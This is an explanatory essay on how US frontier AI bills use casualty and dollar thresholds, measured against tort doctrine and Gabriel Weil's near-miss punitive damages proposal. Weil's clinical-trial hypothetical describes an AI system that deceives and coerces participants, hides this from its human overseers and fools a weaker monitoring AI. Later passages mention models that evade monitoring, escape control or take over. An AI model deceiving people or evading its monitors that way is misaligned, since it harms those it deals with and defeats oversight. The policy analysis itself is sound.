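# Tort scholars on casualty and dollar thresholds in frontier AI bills

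## California's SB 1047: a $500 million threshold inside a duty of care

Since 2024, American legislators have written several bills on the most capable AI models that single out harms above a fixed size. The first to draw wide attention was California's SB 1047, which targeted "critical harms", including mass casualties and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage. Legislators in New York, Illinois and California have since used similar figures for different purposes. A figure may determine which harms a company has to guard against, when it must tell the state about a risk, or whether an injured person can sue.

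Tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, mostly does without casualty or dollar thresholds. Someone who carelessly breaks a neighbour's window has to pay for it, however small the loss. The bills therefore raise the questions of whether a fixed threshold suits negligence law and what happens to people whose losses fall below it. Few liability scholars have attacked or defended a particular figure, so a reader mostly has to infer their views on thresholds from what they say about who should pay for AI accidents, and when.

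### Negligence has no floor

Ordinary tort law is the general, mostly judge-made law of damages suits, with no special AI statute. Its main branch is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Bryan Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) lists the usual elements of a negligence claim. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that they suffered a real injury. The breach must be a factual cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it, and also a "proximate" cause, meaning that the link was not too remote or unforeseeable. The victim has to prove all this to a likelihood of more than 50 percent.

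Injury is the element that matters most for bills about catastrophes. Risky conduct alone, however bad, does not support a claim. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but no one can sue for negligence.

A winning plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter. For a few activities, such as blasting, the law imposes strict liability, which means the defendant must pay even if they took reasonable care.

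A jury usually decides how much care is reasonable, but Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known formula for it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to remove a 1 percent chance of a $300 million loss. The expected loss is $3 million, so a developer that skips the precaution is careless. If the same $2 million only halved the chance, it would save an expected $1.5 million, and the precaution would not be required.

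This formula works the same way above and below $500 million. A 1 percent chance of a $30 million loss justifies spending up to $300,000 to prevent it, and the same chance of a $30 billion loss justifies spending up to $300 million. Juries seldom hear the formula, and nobody knows the probability for a new AI model with much confidence. Still, negligence law follows the same principle, in that the care required grows with the danger and even small dangers require some care.

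### What the enrolled bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. The enrolled text, the version that went to the governor, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It applied to "covered models", at first those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a compute cost above $100 million, along with some costly modified versions of them. Section 22602(g) defined critical harm as any of the following, if a covered model caused or materially enabled it:

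- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
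- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The drafters excluded harms that result from information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. They indexed the dollar figure to inflation but did not put a number on "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether ten deaths were enough, or a hundred. That gap and the open-ended last item made the definition much less fixed than a reader might expect from the $500 million figure.

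At least one of the bill's supporters criticized the $500 million figure early on. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, quotes a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute called the threshold "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in preliminary testing. It wanted developers to deal with a model that could help attack a power grid whether or not the damage would verifiably exceed that amount. The Legislature kept the figure, though by August it had added mass casualties as an alternative to the dollar threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime.

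Section 22603 applied this definition to the developer's duties. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would meet its duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such a harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

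The threshold therefore limited which harms the developer had to take care to prevent. Ordinary negligence law would require the $2 million precaution, but section 22603 would not if the worst possible harm were $300 million, unless a court found that harm comparably grave in some other way. In practice the gap is probably narrower, because the damage a danger could cause rarely has a fixed limit. A weakness that lets one attacker do $300 million of damage might let a luckier one do $3 billion, and taking care against the larger loss would often prevent the smaller one too.

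Under the enforcement clause, section 22606(a)(1), the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for a violation that caused death or bodily harm, harm to property, or theft of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The clause did not use the term "critical harm" or set a casualty or dollar threshold, so a violation that caused one death or damaged one building would have been enough. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, for which the text did not require any injury.

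Many readers understood the bill differently. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* described a power to sue if a company's AI "causes a catastrophic event". On the podcast 80,000 Hours, the host Luisa Rodriguez likewise tied liability to a violation followed by actual critical harm. Even Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary written to correct false claims about the bill, says the Attorney General can sue only once critical harm "is imminent or has already occurred". Other coverage was closer to the text. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) described liability for "harm or imminent threat to public safety", and Fortune (2024) correctly put the $500 million inside the duty of reasonable care.

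The mistake may come from a proposal that the Legislature did not fully adopt. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) describes a letter in which the AI company Anthropic asked the state to move away from enforcement before harm. Developers would instead write their own safety plans, and a developer would share liability if its model caused a catastrophe and a substandard plan had materially contributed. If the bill had adopted that proposal, the threshold would have been the minimum injury required to sue. Wiener told Lovely that he was reluctant to go that far.

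A defendant might have argued for the narrower reading in court on the ground that nobody fails to take care against critical harm unless critical harm follows, but that argument looks weak to me. Negligence treats the careless act and the injury as separate elements, and the argument looks weaker still because the penalty clause has its own list of injuries.

 The bill never became law, so no court had to decide.

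Section 22606(e) provided that the enforcement section did not limit the application of other laws. Section 22608 made the new duties cumulative with existing ones and preserved "any rights or remedies under existing law", so a person with a $50,000 loss could still sue in ordinary tort. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who helped shape the bill, said on 80,000 Hours that everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care, and that the bill reused the phrase partly to remind companies of this. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also treats the bill as clarifying duties that developers already had.

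### A $40 million accident

Suppose a developer spends $110 million on the computing power for a model and then fails to install the cyberattack safeguards its own protocol requires. An attacker uses the model against a regional water utility and causes $40 million in damage, less than a tenth of the $500 million threshold.

The Attorney General would first have to prove a violation, for instance that the developer did not implement its protocol as written. The $40 million of damage would then satisfy the penalty clause. The penalty, paid into a state enforcement fund, could reach 10 percent of the compute cost, or $11 million, for a first violation and 30 percent, or $33 million, for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek monetary damages, as well as punitive damages under section 3294(a) of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice.

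The utility would keep its negligence claim for the damage to its equipment. Businesses that lost only profits while the water was off would have a harder time recovering, because courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, as Choi notes. That obstacle comes from ordinary tort law, not from the $500 million threshold.

The utility might be able to use the violation of SB 1047 to prove its own case through negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can itself show negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Choi mentions the rule in connection with future federal standards for AI safety. Applying it to SB 1047 is an inference from general doctrine.

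The developer would answer that the Legislature was worried about catastrophes, and a $40 million cyberattack was not one. It could cite *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English case in which a shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The plaintiff could not rely on the rule because its purpose was to stop disease from spreading. But drowning and disease are different kinds of harm, whereas a $40 million cyberattack and a $500 million one differ only in amount. The utility could add that the penalty clause covered any harm to property, which suggests that the Legislature had smaller injuries in mind too. The utility seems to have the better argument, though a court could have gone either way.

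Winning a negligence per se argument might not have helped a plaintiff much, because the doctrine helps most where a statute sets a definite rule, like a speed limit. A plaintiff who proves a breach of a statutory duty to "take reasonable care" has proved roughly what ordinary negligence already required. The bill's more definite duties, such as having a working shutdown or following the written protocol, would have been more useful, and so would the published audit reports, as evidence.

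### Choi and Weil on the duty of care

Choi, whose article appeared three days before the veto, welcomed the bill's duty of care as a step in the right direction. He argues that much AI regulation focuses on technical features of the system, such as the computing power behind it, and overlooks the people who build it, whereas negligence law examines their conduct.

Choi has doubts about the word "reasonable", because that standard works when a community broadly agrees on good practice, and software developers have argued about theirs for decades without agreeing. He sees some hope for AI, since the leading developers are few and use similar methods, but he finds the early official standards vague. He suggests that "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers, may fit better. It compares a defendant with actual practice in the field and allows for more than one school of thought.

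SB 1047 had gone a little way towards that. Under section 22606(b), a court judging reasonable care could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks of critical harm. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could match its rivals and still lose. The $500 million threshold helped identify which harms developers had to consider, but the bill left courts to decide how much care a risk of that size required.

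Because of the injury requirement Choi describes, a private plaintiff cannot sue over a near miss. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty for a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety, even if no harm followed.

Gabriel Weil (2024) was less satisfied in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, an article first published by Lawfare. He was writing in May about a draft that used the $500 million figure differently. It listed "hazardous capabilities", including the capability to enable $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or other crime. A developer that could reasonably rule out these capabilities qualified for an exemption from most duties. Other developers had to take listed precautions and write a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The Legislature later replaced that phrase with "reasonable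 care", which Brookings expected to reduce rigour but increase legal certainty.

Weil accepted singling out the most dangerous systems, but he objected that the bill made a developer liable only if it had failed to take the required precautions, when nobody yet knew which precautions would make a frontier model safe. A developer could reasonably conclude that its model was harmless, be wrong, and owe nothing under the bill. Proving a protocol inadequate would be extremely hard if no one had thought of a better one at the time. The August amendments did not remove this difficulty. According to Choi, a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

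Weil proposed strict liability, based on the existing doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, applies it to an uncommon activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argued that building an AI system seems to fit this test if the system could plausibly do more than $500 million of damage, the bill's own figure, and nobody knows how to make it safe. He treated the figure as evidence of how dangerous the activity is, not as a minimum loss for victims. He also wanted developers to be liable for smaller harms that occur "in ways that suggest that catastrophic harm was reasonably likely", which a $500 million minimum would exclude.

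Choi is wary of strict liability. He argues that it works well when the developer knows better than anyone how to reduce the harm, but that it only penalises developers who do not know how to avoid harm at a sensible cost. Weil thinks this ignorance supports strict liability, because a developer that must pay in any case has a reason to look for better methods or delay release. Choi concedes that strict liability should remain the preferred policy for people who think AI is not ready for the public.

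Weil also objected that the draft tied penalties to the cost of training, which is easy to calculate but may have little to do with danger. In the water utility case, the cap would be $11 million whether the missing safeguard had exposed the public to a possible loss of $600 million or $60 billion. He wanted penalties to depend on risk, and punitive damages to reflect harms too large for any developer or insurer to pay.

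The last gap was that Section 22603 of the enrolled bill did not require developers to carry insurance. A developer that would go bankrupt paying a large judgment has little reason to spend money on preventing even larger harms. Weil proposed compulsory insurance, with coverage that rises with a system's hazardous capabilities. This would make more money available for compensatory damages and give a cautious insurer a say before release.

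### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's other threshold, which was based on the size and cost of models. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports his complaint that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system without considering whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes his warning that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom later signed a narrower law, SB 53. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did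 not cover a rogue-AI hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this gap a mistake.

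## Gabriel Weil's proposal: charge for catastrophic risk when smaller harms occur

In January 2024, four months before he criticised SB 1047, Gabriel Weil proposed making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe in lawsuits over much smaller accidents (Weil, 2024, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*). Weil teaches law at Touro University and came to AI from climate policy, where he had argued for taxing carbon so that polluters bear the cost of the harm they do to others. He wants AI developers to bear the cost of their risks too, but nobody can collect payment for the largest harms.

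### Harms too large to pay for

Compensatory damages deter a developer only up to the amount it could pay. A company with $50 billion in assets and insurance loses $50 billion whether its model causes $50 billion or $5 trillion in damage, so the threat of compensatory damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. The company is judgment-proof for the remaining $4.95 trillion, meaning it couldn't pay what a court would award. In an even worse disaster, the courts might stop working or nobody might be left to sue.

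Weil calls the danger of such harms "uninsurable risk". In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he estimated that the largest current insurance policies cover around $10 billion, though his article had used $1 trillion as the limit of insurability. He would start with a low limit and let a developer prove that it could insure more. If a developer could buy $100 billion of coverage, compensatory damages would address risks up to that size, and larger risks would count toward a separate calculation of punitive damages.

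Weil also has a threshold, but people can sue over injuries below it. It marks the point where compensation stops being practical, and it rises with the defendant's ability to pay. It is also far higher than SB 1047's $500 million, since even $10 billion is 20 times that. A $600 million cyberattack could have counted as a critical harm under the bill. A large developer could pay for that, so Weil would leave it to compensatory damages unless the attack had come close to causing something much worse.

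### The clinical trial

Weil calls an accident of that last kind a near miss, meaning a harm small enough to compensate that happened in a way that shows a catastrophe was possible. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from the humans in charge and fools the less capable AI system that monitors it. The drug injures the participants, and they sue.

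The accident shows that the system will deceive people to finish a task. If its goals had been more ambitious, it might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. Weil argues that the people who deployed it probably could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in the milder way.

Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deployment carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Splitting this among the 100 plaintiffs gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so the developer pays $2.01 billion in total.

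The participants' losses are 2 percent of $500 million, so a statute that let people sue, or increased their damages, only when the harm exceeded that amount would miss the kind of case that matters most to Weil. This is an inference, since he does not compare the example with any bill's threshold. A statute could still use a fixed figure to describe the risks a developer must guard against, as SB 1047 did. That would be compatible with his scheme, which also considers how much catastrophic risk the developer took.

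In *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, the host asked Weil what the clinical trial was a near miss for. Weil answered that it depends on what the system could do. The developer may not have risked much if the system had little ability to cause wider harm, but the risk could extend to a takeover if it was highly capable and merely happened to have narrow goals. An easier case is an AI system that tries to make a biological weapon and fails or gets caught.

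### Dividing the bill among plaintiffs

Weil gives a general formula in a post for AI safety researchers, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024). A plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from all the uninsurable outcomes that the developer risked.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
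- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Elasticity here measures how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. If measures that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If the same measures cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, the elasticity is 0.2. In the clinical trial, every plaintiff has the same loss and presumably the same elasticity, so each receives a hundredth of N.

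Weil needs this condition because a developer could otherwise escape punitive damages by preventing only the small accidents. Suppose the cheapest way to protect trial participants is to bar the system from medical work. The system would remain just as likely to deceive people elsewhere, whereas training it not to deceive anyone would protect the participants and reduce that wider risk too. Replying to readers of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), he says that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. The formula does not quite achieve this by itself, because it compares each plaintiff's elasticity with the average. If every injury had the same low elasticity, the ratio would be 1 and the developer would still owe the full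 amount.

Whether $2 billion is the right award also depends on how likely the near miss was. If the developer knew such an accident was certain, it would expect to pay $2 billion, which matches the risk. If the chance was only 10 percent, it would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk. The formula corrects for this if CT is the harm the developer should have expected beforehand. A 10 percent chance of $10 million in harm is an expected harm of $1 million, so each plaintiff's share rises to a tenth of N and the total award to $20 billion. But Weil also suggests measuring CT by the harm the system actually did, which would remove the correction.

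### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

N is the hardest quantity to estimate. Weil suggests listing the ways in which the system could have caused a catastrophe and testing each one. Some tests would estimate whether the system was capable of causing a catastrophe in that way, and others how likely a capable system was to do so. Adding up the expected harm gives a lower bound, because the list will be incomplete. The jury would have to decide what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have thought the risk was before deployment, given what the developer knew or should have known.

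Experts would disagree about these risk estimates in court. On AXRP, Weil said that juries could get individual awards wrong without spoiling the incentive, as long as their errors did not lean consistently in one direction. He gives a better reply in the Lawfare article, which is that a regulator deciding how strict to be must also estimate these risks, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. A jury knows how a particular system failed. The comparison is fair, although a regulator's mistake would not usually cost one company $2 billion.

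The AXRP host also asked about replacing the jury's judgment with a mechanical rule. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a formula that checks an accident against a list of danger signs and raises punitive damages with the number it meets. Weil thought the checklist arbitrary and doubted that it would limit discretion much, since many of its items are matters of degree. He agreed that legislators could write a formula into a statute, and he would welcome one whose terms juries could easily estimate, but he did not think anyone yet knew how to design it. He expected that a rule as simple as a mandatory minimum sentence would not work for estimating uninsurable risk. This is about as close as he comes to a view on fixed rules in general, though he was not talking about the $500 million figure.

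In almost every state, a suit over someone's death covers losses such as medical bills and the family's lost support, but not the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that, by this logic, damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. He doubts a court would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so 1,000 deaths would reach the $10 billion limit of current insurance.

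### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

The clinical trial participants must win a claim before they can get punitive damages. In negligence, they would need to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries. Weil thinks courts will interpret this requirement narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects courts likewise to consider whether an AI developer neglected an available safeguard, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

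Strict liability, which Weil had urged in his criticism of SB 1047, would remove this difficulty. It is the first of two measures he proposes alongside punitive damages. He thinks courts could adopt it without new legislation, but he does not expect them to, because he believes judges will find it odd to put software in the same category as dynamite.

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, which he had wanted SB 1047 to include. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could plausibly do, and the developer could deploy it only after buying enough insurance to cover that harm or, in the Lawfare version, raising enough capital to insure itself. The requirement is aimed mainly at developers who think their models are safe and so do not fear a future lawsuit. They would still have to persuade an insurer and pay the premium whether or not an accident ever happened.

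Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, sees a drawback in this combination. He argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that broad strict liability would duplicate insurance that people already have and greatly increase its total cost. Potential victims could be worse off if the gain in safety were smaller than the extra expense. The objection seems strongest for common injuries that health or disability insurance already covers. It is weaker against liability for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, because nobody's existing policy could cover the losses.

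### Malice and the 200-to-1 ratio

Under current law the plaintiffs would be unlikely to get the $20 million each. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not ordinary carelessness, and SB 1047's punitive damages clause kept a similar requirement. Weil thinks the requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence. He relies on the economic analysis of A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued that punitive damages should make up for cases where a wrongdoer escapes liability. On AXRP he conceded that courts had not followed their advice and would probably not follow his. Judges could not easily drop the requirement for AI alone, so the change would affect the rest of tort law.

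The awards may also be too large to be constitutional, since each plaintiff would receive 200 times the compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million on compensatory damages of $1 million. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. At 9 to 1, punitive damages in the clinical trial case would be $90 million, less than 5 percent of the risk that Weil wants the developer to pay for.

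Weil notes that some precedents allow high multiples. The most helpful to him is probably *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. Almost everyone at risk from Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe would be outside the case, which could be a more serious obstacle for him than the ratio.

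Weil would prefer legislation for these reasons. A state could abolish the malice requirement by statute, and he suggests that a statute would also give developers the fair warning that due process requires. That might help with the ratio, but it is less clear that it would answer the objection about people outside the case. He also told AXRP that legislatures almost never pass reforms that make defendants easier to sue.

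### Should regulation lead?

Weil wrote his Lawfare article as a reply to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, which Lawfare had published in May 2024. They also want tort law to apply to AI developers, but they think regulation should lead, with lawsuits filling the gap until it arrives and supporting it afterwards.

Part of their case is that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large harms when they consider it "enormous" or "indeterminate", and that even a willing judge cannot make a company pay more than it has. Weil agrees that existing law deters such harms too weakly, and he proposes near-miss damages as the remedy. These address the limit on assets better than they address judges' reluctance, since a court may also consider a $2 billion award for $10 million of injuries enormous. That gives him another reason to want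 a statute.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry about something like a winner's curse, in which the most optimistic bidder tends to win an auction and overpay. The companies most eager to release a model may be those that most underestimate its dangers, and the threat of liability does little to restrain a company that expects no accident. Regulation would bind every company, whatever it believed about the risk. Weil would address the problem by requiring insurance, but van der Merwe and colleagues had already questioned how well insurers monitor their customers. They add that insurers usually cap what they will pay and might be unable to cover risks this large and uncertain. If so, Weil's rule would effectively ban some systems. He accepts that a developer unable to find affordable cover or enough capital could not deploy.

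As with SB 1047, Weil objects that nobody yet knows what the rules should require, and adds that officials know less than developers do. Rules can spread established precautions, but they give companies little reason to look for better ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues concede that strict liability gives an especially clear incentive to go beyond the rules, but fear it could discourage useful innovation because developers do not capture all the benefits of their work. Weil would prefer to address this by subsidising those benefits rather than relieving developers of liability for harms.

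The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues would consider legislation on damages above compensation for especially risky behaviour, and Weil accepts some direct regulation. He told AXRP that safety rules could be worthwhile, provided the statute said expressly that they did not displace tort claims. Others have since gone further and used liability to argue against any regulation, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026).

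### Where liability would not be enough

The scheme depends on near misses being likely enough for developers to fear them. On The Cognitive Revolution, Weil gave the example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion. If the largest award anyone could pay is $1 trillion, the chance of a near miss must be at least 1 percent, or 10 times that of the catastrophe, for the developer's expected liability to reach $10 billion. A model that either works well or fails disastrously would not meet this condition.

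Developers might also avoid near misses by keeping a powerful model for internal use, where fewer outsiders could get hurt. Weil replied that internal use can cause accidents too, and that insurance requirements could begin before release. He admitted that this might not be enough, and in such cases he would let a regulator ask a court to restrict or forbid a system. He would also allow this for a system with, say, a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction, because no damages award could cover even the expected harm.

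For some harms, there is no one a plaintiff could plausibly sue. In the Lawfare article, Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by releasing something unsafe. Meta would have contributed to the resulting harm, but too remotely for a court to hold it liable. Election interference is also hard to turn into a damages claim. An American judgment against a foreign developer may also be unenforceable abroad. Weil suggests a treaty requiring countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce each other's tort judgments, but he concedes that it may not be feasible.

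These concessions have not changed his general position. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises his February 2026 talk at Harvard, which again combined strict liability, insurance and punitive damages, with liability as the central pillar of AI governance. In October, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) called for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

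Weil's most relevant later remarks on thresholds are in comments he and Mackenzie Arnold sent to a California working group on AI policy. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, praise liability as proportional because it adjusts to the severity and breadth of the harm. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with a cut-off at any fixed sum. They warn against shielding developers from suits in return for transparency or outside evaluation, and point out that insurance premiums stop reflecting risk if companies are not liable for the harm.

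But they also say that excessive litigation is least worrying where the trigger for liability is "clear and rare", and give extreme risks as their example. A legislator could quote this to support a high dollar threshold, which would make the trigger rare. If the threshold applied to the plaintiffs' losses, though, it would again exclude the clinical trial, where the losses are modest and only the risk is extreme.

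## Thresholds without liability, and liability without thresholds

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state legislators took up its catastrophe threshold and its liability provisions separately. California, New York and Illinois passed laws that keep a catastrophe threshold but give victims no claim. Bills in New York and Rhode Island omit the threshold and would make developers pay for injuries of any size.

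### Three disclosure laws

Newsom signed California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft set the casualty figure at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

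The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has the same definition. So does Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

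The main duty is to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The threshold therefore determines what the developer has to write about. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that neither law requires any particular test. Illinois went further and was the first state to require a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

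| Law | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General seeks the penalties, and victims receive none of the money. The New York and Illinois laws state that they create no private right of action, so private parties cannot sue a developer merely for breaking them.

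The reporting duty covers some events far below the threshold. In Illinois, a developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it injures one person. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This second duty applies even if no one is injured, so the state would learn of some of Weil's near misses, though not necessarily of a model that escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

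California's legislators amended SB 53 to limit some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later State Assembly analysis.

### What New York dropped

The version of RAISE that the New York Legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and replaced most of the bill's text with language from SB 53.

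The amendments helped regulators in one respect. The earlier text counted harm done by a third person only if the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" in it and the harm was a "probable consequence". According to Gluck, the signed law replaced this test with the broader standard of material contribution. But that standard now determines what a developer must disclose, whereas the earlier bill's definition of critical harm determined what it could release. Under the amended law, a developer that described its precautions honestly, followed them and reported its incidents could release a model with a serious risk of catastrophe without violating the statute, and only ordinary tort law would require those precautions to be adequate.

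### Safety plans as evidence

A framework could still matter in a tort suit. Courts commonly let a jury see a company's own safety rules as evidence of what it thought was necessary and feasible, although breaking them is not automatically negligent. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model for hacking ability, then releases one without that testing. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for the broken promise, and someone the model injured could cite it as evidence of carelessness. The plaintiff might learn of it from the Illinois audit reports, which developers must publish with redactions.

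The bar on private suits probably does not prevent this, because the plaintiff would be suing in negligence and using the framework only as evidence. Section 30 of the Illinois law also preserves existing rights and remedies. California's legislators wrote a finding into SB 53 that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This standard is close to Learned Hand's formula and sets no minimum level of harm.

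A framework covers only catastrophic risks, so a plaintiff whom an AI agent injured in a car park can prove little by showing that the developer broke a promise about biological weapons. The plaintiff would have a stronger case if the broken promise concerned a general safeguard, such as human approval before an agent switches off safety equipment.

Developers will cite their frameworks too. A company could tell the jury that it followed a published plan and that an auditor agreed. Courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, and here the evidence seems fairly weak, since the developer wrote the plan and the auditor checked only whether the developer had followed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would require courts to consider a developer's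 safety protocols and testing when deciding whether a model was defective, but compliance with a regulation or industry standard would not by itself defeat a claim. If the developer had failed to keep its test records, the court could assume that they would have counted against it.

Using frameworks as evidence can also make developers less candid. A lawyer who expects every specific promise to be used against the developer in court will advise a vague framework. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the Lawfare article that Weil answered, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though the public depends on them to do so. Largely for this reason, he wants regulators or neutral experts to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before anything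 goes wrong.

### New York's A8833

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who introduced RAISE, also introduced a liability bill in June 2025. The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or A8833, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, the same size thresholds as SB 1047. It sets no minimum level of harm, so any injury that would support an ordinary negligence claim is enough, except in defamation cases.

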